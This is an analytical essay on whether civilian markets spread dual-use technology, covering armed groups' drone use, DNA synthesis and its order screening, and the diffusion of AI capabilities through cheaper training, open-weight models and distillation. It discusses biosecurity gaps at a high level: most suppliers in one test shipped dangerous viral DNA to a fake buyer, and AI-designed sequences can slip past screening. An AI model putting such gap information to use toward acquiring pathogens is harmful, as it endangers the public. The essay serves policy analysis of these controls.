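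Some of the deadliest drone use also relies on state supply. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). ACLED says that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology, and that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply its paramilitary opponents. By comparison, the non-state attacks in Haugstvedt's data killed 494 people in eighteen years. The two figures come from different sources and are not strictly comparable, but on this evidence commercial supply explains how many groups have drones better than how many people drones kill.

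### Did the controls work?

DJI could program its drones not to fly in certain places, a power few arms exporters have had over their customers. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition fighting Islamic State tried to cover the whole city with a no-fly zone of this kind. Islamic State reportedly found workarounds, although Rassler could not establish whether they worked. The group's bombing campaign peaked during the battle, so the zone did not end the threat. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its compulsory flight blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

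Registration, which the United States introduced for most hobby drones in 2015, helps police find the owner of a drone flown carelessly near an airport, but it does little about buyers who never register. Nigeria strictly limits imports of civilian drones, yet jihadists attacked an army base in Borno State with several armed drones in January 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that, according to the researcher Malik Samuel, the jihadists get their drones through smuggling networks.

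Component controls have affected cost more than access. China has tightened its export rules on drones and their parts since 2023, causing delays and raising prices for Ukrainian manufacturers. The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News' *China's direct drone parts supplies to Ukraine fall to 28%* (2026). Some parts declared as Polish or Czech may be Chinese. One manufacturer estimated that replacing all Chinese components with Western ones could raise costs by up to 60%. Ukraine still greatly increased its output, with public money and allies that armed groups seldom have.

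Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) reports that Myanmar's army has also obtained European anti-jamming modules, despite long-standing EU bans. A company on the Chinese border had promised in writing that the modules were not for military use, then diverted them within weeks of delivery. Myanmar's rebels got most of their equipment through China and Thailand because controls on the Indian border were tighter, according to commanders cited in NDTV's *In Myanmar's Civil Strife, The Drone War Has Started Fighting Itself*. India's controls seem to have restricted supply across its own border, but they mainly shifted it to other routes.

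Defences show the most promise, at least where they exist. In Haugstvedt's data up to 2023, defenders intercepted 37.3% of attacks, compared with 21% in his earlier study. But much of the later data comes from Israel and the Red Sea, where wealthy states have strong air defences. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders tried to use counter-drone equipment in only ten of 245 incidents involving armed groups' drones in West Africa and its neighbours between September 2023 and July 2026. Most sites there had basic equipment or none, so this record shows how unevenly defences have spread but is weak evidence of how well they work.

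### Many small harms and one large one

Consumer drones are good evidence that civilian markets make dual-use technology easier to get. Within about a decade of the release of DJI's first Phantom, hundreds of armed groups had used drones in attacks. Import limits and sanctions did not stop determined buyers for long.

Drone attacks are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A group with a hundred drones can carry out many small attacks, but each drone needs its own explosives and usually its own pilot. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* argued that the difficulty of obtaining or making munitions would limit such attacks, and the places where attacks are common tend to be war zones, where munitions are plentiful. Haugstvedt found an average of 0.79 deaths per attack, which falls to about 0.5 without two attacks that also involved missiles and account for 200 of the 494 deaths. He also found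 that most groups chose military or other well-protected targets and did not seem to be seeking mass casualties. The small harms still add up, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that drones have made civil wars longer and deadlier.

An imperfect control helps much more against many small attacks than against attempts at a catastrophe. If it stops nine attempts in ten, it prevents about 90% of the deaths from a thousand small attacks. Against twenty independent attempts at a catastrophe, the same control leaves an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. With only two attempts, the chance is 19%, so the risk depends heavily on how many people would try. The drone record offers little guidance on that number because so few groups used drones intending mass killing. Armies have also been able to learn from hundreds of small drone attacks, while a government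 facing a single catastrophic attack might have no earlier one to study.

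## Has demand from medicine and research spread dangerous biology?

Biotechnology has an open civilian market, as drones do, but its worst case is much more harmful. Unlike a drone's local damage, an outbreak from a single release of a contagious pathogen could spread to many countries.

DNA sequencing reads the order of the chemical letters in a piece of DNA. DNA synthesis makes DNA with the letters in the order a customer specifies. Gene editing changes the DNA inside living cells.

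Hospitals buy sequencing to diagnose inherited diseases and choose cancer drugs, and diagnostics firms build tests around it. Drug makers and universities use all three technologies. In 2023 British regulators approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for two inherited blood disorders. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), drug makers, universities and contract research and manufacturing firms make most purchases of synthetic DNA, and American customers account for 30 to 40% of the world total. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) values the DNA synthesis market at $5.95 billion in 2026 and cites a projection of $24 billion by 2034. Governments fund many university purchases through research grants, which gives them some control over what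 laboratories buy.

### Reading DNA became cheap much faster than writing it

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, a government agency, tracked what its sequencing centres spent to sequence one human-sized genome.

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,200 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

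The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about 180,000 in under 21 years, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Machine makers have since advertised lower prices. In 2025 the American firm Ultima Genomics announced an $80 genome, but such figures usually cover the chemicals and not labour and equipment, which the institute counted.

There is no official record of DNA synthesis prices, but Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst, has collected prices for made-to-order genes for many years. They fell from around $10 per letter of DNA in 2000 to roughly ten cents by the late 2010s, and list prices for ordinary orders were still near that level in the mid-2020s.

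The costs of reading and synthesizing DNA diverged most sharply after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Synthesis firms also learned to make many strands in parallel, but errors build up as a strand gets longer, and finding the faulty copies costs money.

It is hard to say how much commercial demand contributed to either fall. The American government began funding work towards a $1,000 genome in 2004, before hospitals were large customers, and the steepest drop came from a change of technology rather than growing volume. Medical demand probably mattered more afterwards, when it gave manufacturers a reason to keep cutting prices.

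The price of DNA synthesis matters more to the spread of dangerous biology than the price of sequencing. Cheap sequencing increases the number of published pathogen genomes, but it also helps doctors and health agencies identify infections. Synthesis turns a published genome into physical DNA, and its price has fallen far less than that of sequencing.

### How the market reaches new users

A customer can order synthetic DNA on a supplier's website and receive it by post. More than 700 suppliers are known worldwide, and their customers include community laboratories, where amateurs do biology. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of June 2026, says online ordering has given small teams capabilities that only major institutions once had.

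Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA in-house, so no outside supplier needs to see what it makes. The US government described these machines as increasingly common in a Federal Register (2023) notice.

A drug company without a suitable laboratory can pay a contract research organisation to run its experiments, and automated laboratories let customers send instructions to robots. These services make tacit knowledge less of a barrier, because the client buys someone else's skill or the use of a machine that replaces it. The client also loses some secrecy, since the contractor can ask what the work is for.

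Student competitions spread skill in genetic engineering. The largest, iGEM, began in 2004 with five university teams and now attracts around 400 a year from dozens of countries. Each team engineers an organism, and the organisers review the projects for safety. The competition trains many young people in the techniques and also teaches them what responsible laboratories refuse to do.

All this is good evidence that these technologies have spread and been adopted. Scholars disagree about whether their spread has also given more people the ability to make and use a dangerous pathogen.

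### The horsepox paper

In 2018 the virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built the horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not considered a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which was one of the deadliest diseases in history before vaccination eradicated it. The work had a commercial purpose, since the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals wanted a safer smallpox vaccine.

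Evans told the magazine *Science* that the project had cost about $100,000 and taken about half a year. A World Health Organization committee that discussed the result before publication concluded that it had not required exceptional knowledge or skill, or much money or time. Many biosecurity experts took this to mean that a small team could do the same with smallpox. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, argued that the paper made this easier. He also considered the vaccine a weak justification, because safer smallpox vaccines already existed and demand for another was small.

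Evans replied that the paper proved only what virologists already expected. Researchers in New York had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and others had since reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The journal's reviewers of dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Comparison with the 2002 poliovirus project supports the more worried side, since that project took about three years and horsepox has a far longer genome. But Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, and the committee's remark about ordinary skill was specialists' judgement of other specialists' work. The paper is strong evidence that a small expert team no longer needs a state's budget to build such a virus, but only weak evidence about what a newcomer could do.

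### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientific knowledge works in practice, interviewed the people involved in the 2002 poliovirus experiment. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* she argues that security analysts had treated the published paper as a recipe. But one important step depended on skill that laboratory members learned from each other, and even trained scientists could struggle with it. Vogel uses the term "biotech revolution" for the view that technology alone determines the threat, and argues that analysts should study the people and organisations that use the technology.

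Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about whole weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Her main case is the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. When the Soviet government moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, older sites sent written instructions and experienced staff, but it still took several years to make the process work there. Secrecy added to the difficulty, because scientists in one institute could not easily learn how another had solved the same problem.

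The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, great wealth and several trained scientists. It bought equipment on the civilian market through front companies. From 1990 it tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no one is known to have died as a result. Later analysis showed that the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 report by the Center for a New American Security, found that the cult's leaders had favoured loyalty over expertise.

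Both cases also give reason for concern. The Soviet programme produced weapons, and an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Aum turned to chemical weapons and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig and his colleagues noted that the cult kept trying after its failures and that the police were slow to stop it. A group that is able to make repeated attempts can cause harm even if only one succeeds.

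Both cases also predate cheap mail-order genes. The Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s and Aum's in 1995, so neither is evidence of how much today's market would have helped. One aim of synthetic biology is to replace craft skill with standard parts and automated steps. Researchers are also testing whether AI can give novices some of the skill they lack.

Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley can answer that buying DNA removes only one obstacle. Suppose a project has five difficult steps and a group has a 30% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If the market makes one step certain, the chance rises to 0.81%. Both the worried side and the sceptics can cite this result, because the chance more than triples but stays below 1%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but one recruit with the right training might remove several obstacles at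 once.

How far the historical cases apply also depends on a group's aim. The Soviet government wanted reliable weapons in military quantities. A group trying to start an outbreak would need much less industry, though it would still need a working pathogen and people able to handle it. The organisational barrier therefore protects best against large programmes, as it does with other technologies. The evidence on small groups comes mainly from a few failures, such as Aum's.

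### Screening the orders

A DNA supplier sees the exact sequence a customer wants, whereas a drone dealer cannot see what a customer will do with the aircraft. DNA synthesis could therefore serve as a chokepoint (a scarce material, machine or supplier that anyone who wants the technology must use), but only if most suppliers check their orders.

Screening software compares each DNA order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff examine the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Jason Gammack, the head of a synthesis company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the international standard with British, American and industry rules. Under all of them, suppliers should verify every customer's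 identity. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous agent, suppliers should also check that the customer and the use are legitimate.

Suppliers began this work themselves. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 with a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The consortium has long claimed that its members, which include large Chinese firms such as BGI, account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the 700-odd known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if a few large firms do most of the business, and some small firms may screen without announcing it. But someone with bad intentions would look for a firm that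 does not screen, so the share of suppliers that screen matters more for security than their share of sales.

Screening coverage is particularly uneven outside the richest countries. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said the suppliers they used did little or no screening, mainly because few governments there have clear rules. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, but no national screening guidance.

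Screening costs money and delays orders, and Gammack warns that suppliers who skip it may win business from competitors who don't. Many suppliers therefore want compulsory rules that bind their rivals too. This is unusual, since firms with a large civilian market more often resist controls. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter of June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins caution that large firms can afford such rules more easily than small ones, so regulation could also protect large firms from new competitors.

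Suppliers that take part in screening can still miss dangerous orders. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which an invented organisation without a laboratory ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, which had promised to check orders. AI design tools make screening harder because they can produce sequences that look less like the known threats in a database. Major suppliers have updated their software in response, but later tests found that its performance still varied.

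### The rules in late 2026

| | State of the rules | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion from it |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed law under debate, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

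The American rules have changed repeatedly. The government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened, with the first requirements due in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

The new policy is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory. The 2024 framework initially set the threshold at 200 letters. Suppliers must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least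 eight years. A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Government testers will also try to get past the screening, so officials no longer have to rely on suppliers' assurances.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the private market. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill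 Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Separate American laws already restrict the possession and export of certain pathogens, regardless of who funds the work.

DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) covers suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines. It asks suppliers to verify all customers and have them update their details every 18 months. In February 2026 a minister again described the guidance as voluntary, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). In August the government was planning safeguards against terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

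The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) would go further than either. It would require screening across the whole market, with audits by member states, reports of suspicious transactions and screening built into benchtop machines. But health ministers first debated it only in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports, and a committee of the Austrian parliament was still discussing it in October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

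National rules can affect suppliers abroad, because foreign firms that want American customers have to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins think regulating the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. This argument applies best to a law covering every American buyer. The present policy gives foreign suppliers a reason to screen only if they want federally funded customers.

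Even complete screening of DNA orders would not prevent every attempt to make biological weapons. It would not have stopped Aum, which did not use synthetic DNA, or Soviet weapons scientists, who made their own. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes plans by the nonprofit Sentinel Bio to work on safeguards for contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues also report that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. They want more than 80% of suppliers and benchtop makers to screen by 2030, but admit that technical advances could make synthesis screening less reliable than they had hoped.

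### Has the number of capable people grown?

The number of people with some of the relevant skills has almost certainly grown. More people order synthetic DNA, more students learn to engineer organisms, and small expert teams have done work that once took longer or looked impossible. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated from the number of people earning relevant doctorates that tens of thousands could assemble some viruses from synthetic DNA. His estimate does not show how many of them could complete every step of an attack or would want to.

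The record of attacks gives little sign that the capability to carry them out has grown. No publicly known attack has used a pathogen built from synthetic DNA. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and material from a state programme, not from the civilian market. But so few groups have attempted biological attacks that capability could rise greatly without changing the record.

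Intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated biological weapons programmes. Western governments did not grasp the size of the Soviet programme until senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. In 2003 the United States went to war partly over Iraqi biological weapons that did not exist. Small groups are harder to observe than states because they need fewer people and less equipment. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. The discovery shows that people can set up a laboratory without permission, but not that they could have made a weapon in it.

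Demand from medicine and research has clearly made parts of the work of producing a dangerous pathogen cheaper and more familiar, but nobody has shown how many more people can now do all of it. Measuring this directly would require asking people of varying skill to make such a pathogen, which no responsible researcher would do. Studies of single steps or harmless substitutes are safer, but they leave out the work of joining the steps together, where Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley expect most groups to fail.

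## How fast does commercial demand spread AI capabilities?

Anyone with an internet connection can start using an AI model within minutes, whereas a drone or a synthetic gene has to be shipped. ChatGPT, the largest AI assistant, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Google reports a billion monthly users for its rival app Gemini, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, but a monthly count also includes people who open the app only once. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had first projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

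### Firms and professions

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, reproduces the answers.

| Share of US employers using AI | 3–16 November 2025 | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 19 October–1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
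| All sectors | 17.3% | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | 18.1% | 27.6% | 25.3% |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI after an executive order. An earlier change to the question affected comparability more. Until November 2025, the question covered only use "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes that September. About 30% answered yes to the broader question by February 2026, and 40.7% by October. Among firms with five to nine employees, 21.1% answered yes in October.

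In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of American firms used AI, but the share was 32% when each firm was weighted by its number of employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Most American employers are small, so the unweighted figure understates how many people work for a firm that uses AI.

About a quarter of health care and social assistance firms now use AI. The 27.6% in the table looks like a temporary jump, since the figure was 24.8% two weeks earlier. AI use among wholesale distributors, the part of logistics that buys, stores and ships goods for other firms, was below the national rate in the first half of 2026, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

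Surveys of scientists about their use of language models depend on what they will admit, but the vocabulary of their papers offers another measure. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated from a sudden rise in certain words that scientists had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. This estimate covers writing rather than laboratory work.

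Software developers are much further ahead. In a survey for Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, 79% of developers used open models, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Most of these are open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, whereas a closed model stays on its owner's computers.

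### How customers pay for larger models

Training a leading model costs far more than it used to. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Customers help pay for training through subscriptions and usage fees, and investors are more willing to put up money against future sales when the number of customers is growing. A company can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train its next model.

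Customers may pay for about half of OpenAI's spending in 2026 and investors for the rest, but this split is uncertain because it is based on forecasts. PYMNTS relays a July 2026 report that OpenAI expected $25 billion in revenue that year and $25 billion in cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income.

Heavy use does not always bring in revenue. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. According to figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, closed providers took 96% of the revenue for models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights. The two figures are almost a year apart, but they suggest that customers spend mainly on the most advanced closed models, while much cheaper open ones account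 for a large part of the use.

### The access effect and the performance effect

A smaller actor does not need $100 million to match an older model, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money invested in training. The function *f*ₕ turns that money into compute, the number of computing operations it can buy, and depends on how good and how cheap the hardware is. The function *f*ₐ turns compute into performance, *p*, and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. It differs from capabilities, such as solving coding problems, which may appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

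As efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance, so the largest spenders advance too (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and hardware and algorithms together become *g* times as efficient each year. An actor with a budget of *B* dollars can train it after

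*t* = log($100 million ÷ *B*) ÷ log *g*

years.

| Training budget | Wait if efficiency improves threefold a year | Wait if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | none | none |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

By the time an actor with $10 million can afford the capability, $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. By the time an actor with $100,000 can afford it, $100 million buys one that would have cost $100 billion. The small actors eventually get what the large actor had earlier, but the large actor stays ahead.

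Developers with smaller budgets can catch up with the leaders if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves accuracy very little. Pilz and colleagues point out that a practical ceiling has the same effect, because once a model is good enough for a task, the people doing that task gain little from further improvement.

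Rising training budgets slow this spread, because more expensive models take longer to come within reach of actors with less money. If the cost of matching a given model falls threefold a year, an actor with $100,000 would match GPT-3 about three and a half years after its release, but would need 6.3 years to match GPT-4.

The waits in the table are probably too short for anyone who trains a model from scratch. They are calculated as if everyone had access to every improvement, but OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Other firms have to rediscover unpublished methods or hire people who know them. Large training runs also require skilled engineers, and an actor with exactly $100,000 cannot afford a failed attempt.

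### How fast does efficiency improve?

The older evidence in Pilz and colleagues is fairly consistent, with the cost of a given AI capability falling three- to fourfold a year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years later, or about 3.2-fold a year. In image recognition, the compute that algorithms needed halved every nine months, while the chips used for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, which together cut costs about 3.6-fold a year.

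For language models, which matter more today, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. Combined with the same hardware trend, this gives about a fourfold improvement a year, with a range of 2.6-fold to 7.5-fold. Both columns of the table above are therefore plausible.

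A later case suggests a rate near the upper end. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, then 21 months old. If GPT-4 did cost $100 million, the cost of training a model at that level fell about fivefold a year. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments and the price of its chips, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the GPT-4 figure covers.

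The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one, but estimates of how fast it has fallen conflict. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of only five to ten a year and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues compared prices per unit of text, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of completing a whole test, and newer models often write far more text before they answer. The most extreme declines also come from short periods, when competition between sellers can cut prices quickly without any gain in efficiency.

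Even at the slower estimated rate, someone who only wants to use a model would pay between $10 and $40 in two years for a task that costs $1,000 today.

### How to skip the wait

An actor with $100,000 has little reason to wait years to train a model that someone else has already trained. The quickest alternative is to use the owner's service, where the wait can be close to zero. In August 2026 OpenAI gave people with free accounts a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and lifted the limit on ordinary text conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. But the model stays on the company's computers, so the company can refuse requests, close accounts and change the model.

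A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of them, since it can't recall the copies. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from January 2026 onward, based on an index that combines many tests. The best open models were eight points behind on that index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously estimated the lag at three months.

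*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first public closed model to get the same score. The closed model was released 93 days earlier.

| Measured by | Basis | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
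| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months (93 days) |

The lag varies a good deal by release and by task. Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from pictures, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag on cyber tasks. The averages probably understate the lag somewhat, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. Closed companies may also have had stronger models in private before they released them.

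In the invented example, the wait falls from 6.3 years to four months, but the actor still needs somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and requires at least eight of Nvidia's top data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on an index where the top models scored in the low sixties. Most people will therefore rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, so there is again an intermediary that could notice misuse. That intermediary may not be the model's developer, and it may check much less.

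Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is cheaper than training from scratch. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca this way for less than $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples and trained an existing small Meta model on them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its knowledge. Richer examples work better. In 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained step-by-step reasoning by its own R1 model.

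Commercial demand makes distillation hard to prevent, because a company cannot sell answers without showing them to its customers. It can look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions, or hide the model's reasoning. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were distilling American models improperly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation has shortened the open-weight lag, since Chinese laboratories also do capable research of their own.

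Someone who stole a model's weights would have the complete model rather than an imitation. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief would still need the hardware to run the model, but would not be constrained by the owner's safeguards. Unlike the other shortcuts, theft also works for models that a company has never sold or released.

### Does real use spread slowly?

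The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish between better methods, useful products, and the changes in habits, rules and organisation that people must make before a product has much effect. Like Ding, they think these changes happen slowly.

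One reason is that a model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely adopted hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it. Regulators and careful customers will therefore want evidence that takes years to collect. Another reason is that much of what workers know is tacit and therefore missing from the text that models learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the rapid growth in chatbot users conceals how little many of them use the technology. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

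Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that many firms have adopted AI but still use it lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

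Integration is even rarer. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% were using AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most, so the share among all small businesses is probably lower. Even developers, who use AI heavily, often don't get past experiments. In Mozilla's survey, only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

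AI adoption is moving faster than a timescale of decades would suggest. The share of American employers using AI rose by about two-fifths between November 2025 and early October 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, half would be using it by the summer of 2028. Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI, but their forecast at the end of 2025 was close. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed.

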